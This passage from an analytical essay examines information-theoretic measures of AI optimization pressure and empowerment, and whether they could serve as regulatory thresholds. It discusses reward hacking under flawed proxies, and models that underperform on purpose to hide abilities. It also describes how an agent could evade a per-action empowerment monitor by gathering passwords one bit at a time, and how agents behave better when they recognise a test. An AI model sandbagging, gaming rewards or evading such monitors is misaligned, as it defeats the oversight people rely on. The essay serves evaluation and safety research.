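This is because the first small increase in λ changes the expected true reward at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and true rewards across the starting policies. If the two rewards tend to rise together, a small increase in λ raises the expected true reward. The theorem shows that a useful limit exists, but it doesn't give the right value of λ or a minimum size for the improvement.

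The formula for P is the same as that of Cross and colleagues' Boltzmann optimizer, with λ as their power level k. Their result that a single disagreement can be catastrophic also has a version for worlds with a continuous range of states. An agent can pass the test of agreement, however strict, and still place a very high value on the state people like least and a narrow range of states around it. An agent that values all the right things can also do badly if it weighs them differently from people. For example, an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but not in the same proportion as the owners, might serve as many meals as possible and leave every customer unhappy.

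These proofs concern unlimited power and show that such values are possible, not that training is likely to produce them. A larger version of one of their examples, a railway junction where the agent overvalues a crash, shows what happens at moderate power. Suppose there are a million equally likely switch settings. People value half of them at 0.9, the one that causes a crash at 0, and the rest at 0.4. The agent assigns the same values, except that it values the crash at 1.

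| Power k | KL from start | Chance of a crash | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in a million | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.94 bits | 1 in 185,000 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.55 bits | 1 in 24 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 19.9 bits | 99.9% | 0.001 |

A limit of 1 bit would keep nearly all the benefit and avoid nearly all the danger. But the chance of a crash rises several thousandfold between 0.94 and 1.55 bits, so a developer who set the limit slightly too high would lose most of the protection. The safe level also depends on how rare the crash was at the start and how much the agent overvalues it, and the developer wouldn't know either.

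### From outputs to effects

A limit on outputs does limit how far the new model's effects can depart from the starting model's, but not how serious those effects are. If both models do the same job in the same environment, the KL divergence between their effects can't exceed the divergence between their complete sequences of outputs, because processing the outputs can't add divergence. But if the starting model would approve a payment half the time, always approving it is a divergence of only 1 bit, however large the payment is. As in the password case, a few bits can also be enough to cause a very large effect.

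Limits on each action can also miss small changes that add up. A delivery robot that turns slightly further left than usual at every corner takes nearly the same actions as before, but may end up in a different part of town. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore limits changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state. In several test environments with flawed rewards, this led to better performance on the true reward than limiting changes in the distribution of actions.

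The method uses the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the squared difference between each probability ratio and 1. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

This divergence also provides a floor under the true reward. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r, above zero, over the states and actions of the trusted policy. We can split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an error that is uncorrelated with it. A policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the average error by at most √χ² of the error's standard deviations. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations, it follows that

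true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the trusted one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this method, gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a less reliable proxy needs a tighter limit.

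The limit covers only the states included in the model, so, like EELMA, it can miss what users do after a conversation ends. It also compares the system with a trusted policy in the same position, not with a world without an AI system. If a company connects an unchanged chatbot to its payment system, the chatbot's divergence from its starting point is still zero, even though the chatbot's mistakes can now move money.

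## Could any of these measures set a threshold for AI systems?

Connecting a chatbot to a company's payment system also doesn't affect whether it crosses the main legal thresholds, because those depend on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the government has since revoked it.

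Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that neither rule covers the computation a model uses at run time. If a model that answers in one pass needs 10²⁶ training operations to gain an ability, one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts might need only 10²⁴, which is a tenth of the EU threshold.

Developers also need less training compute than many people assumed. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes training after pretraining. A commenter replied that the largest models may still have used more.

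Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss some capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026.

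Compute still has practical advantages. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) suggests using compute only as a floor, so that high compute would place a system in a more restricted tier but low compute would not exempt it.

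### Capability levels

Developers' safety frameworks use capability levels instead. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping people who have basic technical training make and use a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if a model gains it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test, in which novices work through a simulation of the key steps with and without the model. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps.

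*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe". SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but such vague wording makes it hard to tell what would count as a violation.

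Most of the companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already listed. A general measure of steering might help find such risks, since it wouldn't require anyone to name the dangerous ability in advance.

### A threshold based on prediction

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared limit based on information theory. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for tracking *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, is the average over tokens of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, so lower values mean better predictions.

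*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, 0.7 is about 1 bit per token, which means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

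These bits describe prediction and not steering, but the proposal has met some of the same difficulties as the measures in earlier sections:

- **Units.** Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. If a passage costs two models 100 bits each, and one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, they score 1 bit and 0.71 bits per token. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies also use different test texts.
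- **Missing abilities.** Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.
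- **Gaming.** Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one.

The trend in log-perplexity is also hard to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Improvement in capability scores didn't speed up as much.

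Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as part of a wider agreement. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to developing new systems.

### Measuring work done

The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

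A long horizon doesn't imply reliability. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, a model with an eight-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also mostly software problems that a computer can grade, so an evaluator can learn little from it about how well a model persuades people or works among people who resist.

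The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index covers paid work, but a system may be able to do serious damage without meeting a client's standards.

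Another approach is to estimate the share of AI research that AI leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes such a metric. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated its share at 26% for August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The share doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI took over 26% of the work and did it instantly, and nothing else changed, research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast.

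METR checked the speed more directly and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead that companies log what they use their computers for and limit the share that goes to making AI more capable. They estimate that strict auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. This would limit what a company does without measuring what any one system can do.

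None of these figures has units that mean the same thing all along the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares them with temperature, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter. Going from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index adds nearly 39 percentage points, but nobody knows whether the next 39 would be as big an improvement. Bits seem better in this respect, since one more bit of noiseless empowerment always doubles the number of reachable outcomes, though that doesn't necessarily double the danger.

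### What a threshold metric has to do

A number that triggers duties or safeguards has to pass five tests:

1. **Cost.** Someone can estimate it at acceptable cost.
2. **Comparability.** The same score means the same thing for different systems and environments.
3. **Danger.** More dangerous systems get higher scores.
4. **Model and access.** The score shows whether a change comes from the model or from what people have connected it to.
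5. **Gaming.** Developers can't easily manipulate it, and a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming.

The fourth test is harder than it looks because ability and access amplify each other's effects. Suppose an old agent makes an unauthorised payment in 1% of trials with ordinary permissions and 5% with administrator access, while a new agent does so in 2% and 60%. Changing only the model adds 1 percentage point and changing only the access adds 4, but changing both adds 59. An evaluator must test all four combinations to detect this interaction. Toh and Jain's scheme places a system in the highest tier that any single factor indicates, so it could miss two moderate increases that are dangerous together.

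Permissions also change after testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an audit finding lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions stops being true. Under that rule, giving an agent a new password could require a new test.

Deliberate underperformance affects every measure that relies on what a model does in a test. A high score shows that the model can do the task, but a model that can do it may still score low. Larsen and colleagues suggest an extra round of training to bring out hidden abilities, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Measures that rely on training records or a list of permissions avoid the problem because they aren't calculated from the model's behaviour.

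The table applies the five tests to today's thresholds, their practical rivals and the measures from earlier sections.

| Measure | Affordable? | Comparable? | Rises with danger? | Separates model from access? | Resists gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes: developers already count it | Partly: newer methods do more with less | Partly: efficient models can be dangerous | Yes: covers only the model | Partly: run-time computation gets round it |
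| Perplexity | Yes: needs only a test text | Partly: tokens and texts differ | Partly: misses reinforcement learning | Yes: covers only the model | Partly: odd training choices raise it |
| Capability levels | Partly: human trials are expensive | Partly: each developer writes its own | Yes: each level names a danger | Partly: only if tests fix the tools | No: a model can conceal an ability |
| Time horizon | Partly: people must time long tasks | Partly: mostly software tasks | Partly: skill isn't always dangerous | Partly: only with identical tools | No: a model can fail on purpose |
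| Remote Labor Index | Partly: people must judge the work | Partly: only freelance projects | Partly: most paid work is harmless | Partly: only with identical tools | No: a model can do poor work on purpose |
| Share of AI research led by AI | Partly: needs internal records | No: "led" has no shared definition | Partly: some research improves safety | No: depends on what staff delegate | No: a company can relabel work |
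| Yudkowsky's optimization power | Partly: needs many trials | No: depends on the default | No: rare, harmless results score high | No: scores the joint result | No: deliberate failure lowers it |
| Utility gain, least disturbance, description length | Partly: also need a utility function | No: defaults or units are arbitrary | Partly: only if utilities include harm | No: better access also raises utility | No: deliberate failure lowers them |
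| Requisite variety | Partly: someone must list responses | No: depends on how one divides states | No: ignores severity | Partly: can count available and used responses | Partly: misses unlisted responses |
| Bounds on information used | Yes: need only success rates in a small test | Partly: only within one test | No: a menu and a payroll can need equal bits | No: information may come from either | No: deliberate failure conceals knowledge |
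| Empowerment | Partly: easy only for short lists of options | No: depends on outcomes and horizon | No: harmless options count fully | Yes: mostly describes access | Partly: failure can't lower it, but it misses unlisted actions |
| Empowerment per joule | Partly: someone must meter the energy | No: depends on idle energy | No: commands cost the same whatever they do | No: hardware efficiency matters too | No: wasting energy lowers it |
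| Path entropy and occupancy | No: need the odds of every path | No: depend on horizon and noise | No: pure noise scores high | No: mix agent, access and chance | No: removing harmless noise lowers them |
| POWER | No: needs the best policy for many goals | No: depends on the rewards averaged over | Partly: harmless states also raise it | Yes: assumes perfect skill | Partly: failure can't lower it, but redefining states can |
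| Attainment and individual power | Partly: need trials of every goal | Partly: only for the same goals | Yes: if the goals are dangerous ones | No: skill and access both raise them | No: deliberate failure lowers them |
| Goal revelation and realised influence | Partly: need many varied goals | No: depend on the mix of goals | No: swapped buttons leave them unchanged | No: more options can raise both | No: repeating one behaviour lowers them |
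| Effective empowerment (EELMA) | Yes: hours on one graphics processor | No: scores vary by website | Partly: invalid tool calls also raise it | No: uses records of both together | No: inactivity lowers it |
| Log-based floor for users | Partly: needs each user's real goal | Partly: only for the same goals | Partly: a fall may mean lost control | No: users' own skill matters too | No: guessing goals from results inflates it |
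| Power through advice | No: needs what users would do alone | No: reliance varies between users | Partly: depends on the subject | No: includes users' habits | No: good advice can build reliance first |
| MEG and policy ratios | Partly: need many observed decisions | No: grow with the number of decisions | No: thermostats can score high | No: more options can raise the maximum | No: random actions lower them |
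| Use of available abilities | Yes: short tasks are enough | Partly: only on the same tasks | No: a weak model can score high | Partly: allows for ability, not access | No: holding back on every task conceals it |
| Error-incoherence | Yes: needs about 30 runs per task | Partly: only on the same tasks | No: ignores the size of the error | No: tools also affect errors | No: deliberate randomness raises it |
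| KL and other limits on optimization pressure | Yes: developers can estimate it in training | No: depends on method and starting model | No: one bit can approve any payment | Yes: covers only the model | Partly: a KL cap misses rare actions, a ratio cap limits them |

No measure passes all five tests. Capability levels and attainment do best on the danger test because someone has chosen the dangerous goals by hand. The measures that do best on the gaming test describe a model's training or its surroundings, which are only loosely related to what the model will do.

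### Comparing agents in one fixed environment

Several of the failures in the table matter less if every agent faces the same test. An evaluator could build a copy of an office network and give each agent the same permissions, goals and time limit. The evaluator has to settle the list of outcomes, such as changes to files, accounts and payments, before testing starts, so that nobody can choose a list that favours a particular agent.

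The evaluator would also run an idle agent and one that picks valid actions at random. If the random agent has the highest effective empowerment, the score mostly measures variety. The evaluator should measure influence over a whole run rather than per action, since an agent that works in small steps may otherwise look weak, as o3 perhaps did in Song and colleagues' tests.

This takes a lot of data. A standard statistical test needs about 2,300 runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 14% and 17%. Estimates like EELMA's are also unlikely to be reliable much above log₂ 256 = 8 bits, because a predictor that nearly always picks the right observation out of 256 has little left to learn. An evaluator worried about very influential agents would therefore get the least reliable estimates for those agents.

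The ranking may also change in a different environment. An agent that is cautious with a company's files may be reckless with its advertising budget, and an agent that recognises that the copy is a test may behave better than usual. Reporting attainment for a few dangerous goals alongside the influence score would at least reveal an agent that has little influence overall but reliably gains access to the payroll.

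### Flagging actions that widen an agent's options

An alarm could go off when an agent's empowerment suddenly rises. The simplest version needs a map of which settings each password or account lets its holder change. If an agent could reach N₁ combinations of settings before an action and N₂ after it, the action adds log₂(N₂/N₁) bits of empowerment.

Suppose an agent can put a project into any of four states, then finds a password that controls ten separate on/off settings. It can now reach 4 × 1,024 combinations, 10 bits more than before. An alarm based on this count would go off even if the agent never used the password and was trying to look harmless.

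An agent could avoid a limit of 5 bits per action by collecting ten passwords one at a time, if each controls a single on/off setting and so adds only 1 bit. A monitor therefore needs to keep a running total from the start of the task, including permissions that the agent passes to other agents. It also needs a separate list of critical controls, because a switch that shuts down a factory adds 1 bit, the same as a switch for a desk lamp.

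Many organisations have no accurate map of permissions, and a map can't include a software flaw that nobody has found. A learned score for each action, like the one that rated valid logins above invalid ones in EELMA's tests, could fill some of the gaps. But actions that widen an agent's options are rare. If there are five in every 100,000 actions, and an alarm based on the score catches all five but also flags 1% of the rest, only about one alarm in 200 is real, and people will probably stop reading them.

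Some dangerous actions don't widen the agent's options. For example, deleting a company's only backup gives the agent no new options, but it leaves the staff unable to recover from a later mistake.

### Tracking the power that users retain

To detect losses like this, an organisation would have to measure people's options as well as the agent's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' log-based lower bound is a starting point, as long as users state their goals before the system acts.

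Logs don't show what users could do without the AI system. Suppose that over a year their success rate with the system rises from 90% to 95%, while their rate without it falls from 80% to 60%. The logs would record only the improvement. To detect the decline, the organisation would need regular sessions in which randomly chosen users work without the system. It should also test whether users can still stop the system, overrule it and undo what it has done.

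People may also change what they ask for. If a system handles three kinds of request well and ignores the others, users may learn to make only those three, and the success rate will rise as their real choices shrink. Users who give up no longer appear in the logs. Averages can also hide a badly affected group. If success falls from 90% to 45% for a tenth of users and stays the same for everyone else, the overall rate drops only to 85.5%.

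A fall in these figures is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that an AI system has gained power. People may have taken on harder goals, or another part of the organisation may have got worse.

### The case for a general threshold in bits

A threshold in "bits of steering" would apply to a complete system rather than to a model's training. The measured value would change when someone connects a chatbot to a payment system, lets a model reason for longer or joins many agents together, none of which changes training compute. The measure could also detect abilities that no framework has listed. It wouldn't have to be perfect, because regulators already use training compute, which is an imperfect guide to danger. They could also review a system that crosses the threshold more closely instead of banning it.

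Very low empowerment also guarantees that an agent has little influence over the measured outcomes. If its empowerment over them is C bits, switching between any two of its actions can't change the probability of any event by more than √(2C ln 2). That limit is about 3.7 percentage points when C = 0.001 bits, and when C = 0 the agent's actions have no effect on those outcomes. The guarantee holds for any model in the same position, however capable, provided that the list of actions is complete.

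But the guarantee is useful only when influence is very close to zero. At 1 bit, the formula gives a limit of more than 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. For severe harms, even tiny influence matters. An agent that can raise the chance of a disaster from zero to one in a million has about half a millionth of a bit of influence over whether it happens. No realistic number of trials could measure that, so the assurance would have to come from physically separating the systems.

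### The case against it

No threshold above zero bits separates dangerous systems from harmless ones. If a regulator set the threshold at 20 bits, a controller for 21 decorative lamps would exceed it with 21 bits, while an agent that can switch off a power station would have only 1. Lowering the threshold to 1 bit would include that agent, but also every thermostat that can turn a heater on and off. Better estimates wouldn't help, because these figures are already exact.

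Counting only outcomes that matter, or giving the most harmful ones more weight, would exclude the lamps. But the score would then depend mostly on the list of important outcomes, and writing that list means naming dangers in advance, which a general measure was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer could also lower the score by describing outcomes in less detail, for example by recording only whether a bank account is open and not how much money is in it.

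Once a regulator has named a dangerous outcome, an agent's influence in bits is less useful for setting a threshold than the probability that the agent could cause that outcome. An agent that can choose among a thousand ways to cause a blackout has about 10 bits of influence over how the blackout happens, and an agent with one reliable way has none. If both can cause a blackout whenever they try, they need the same safeguards.
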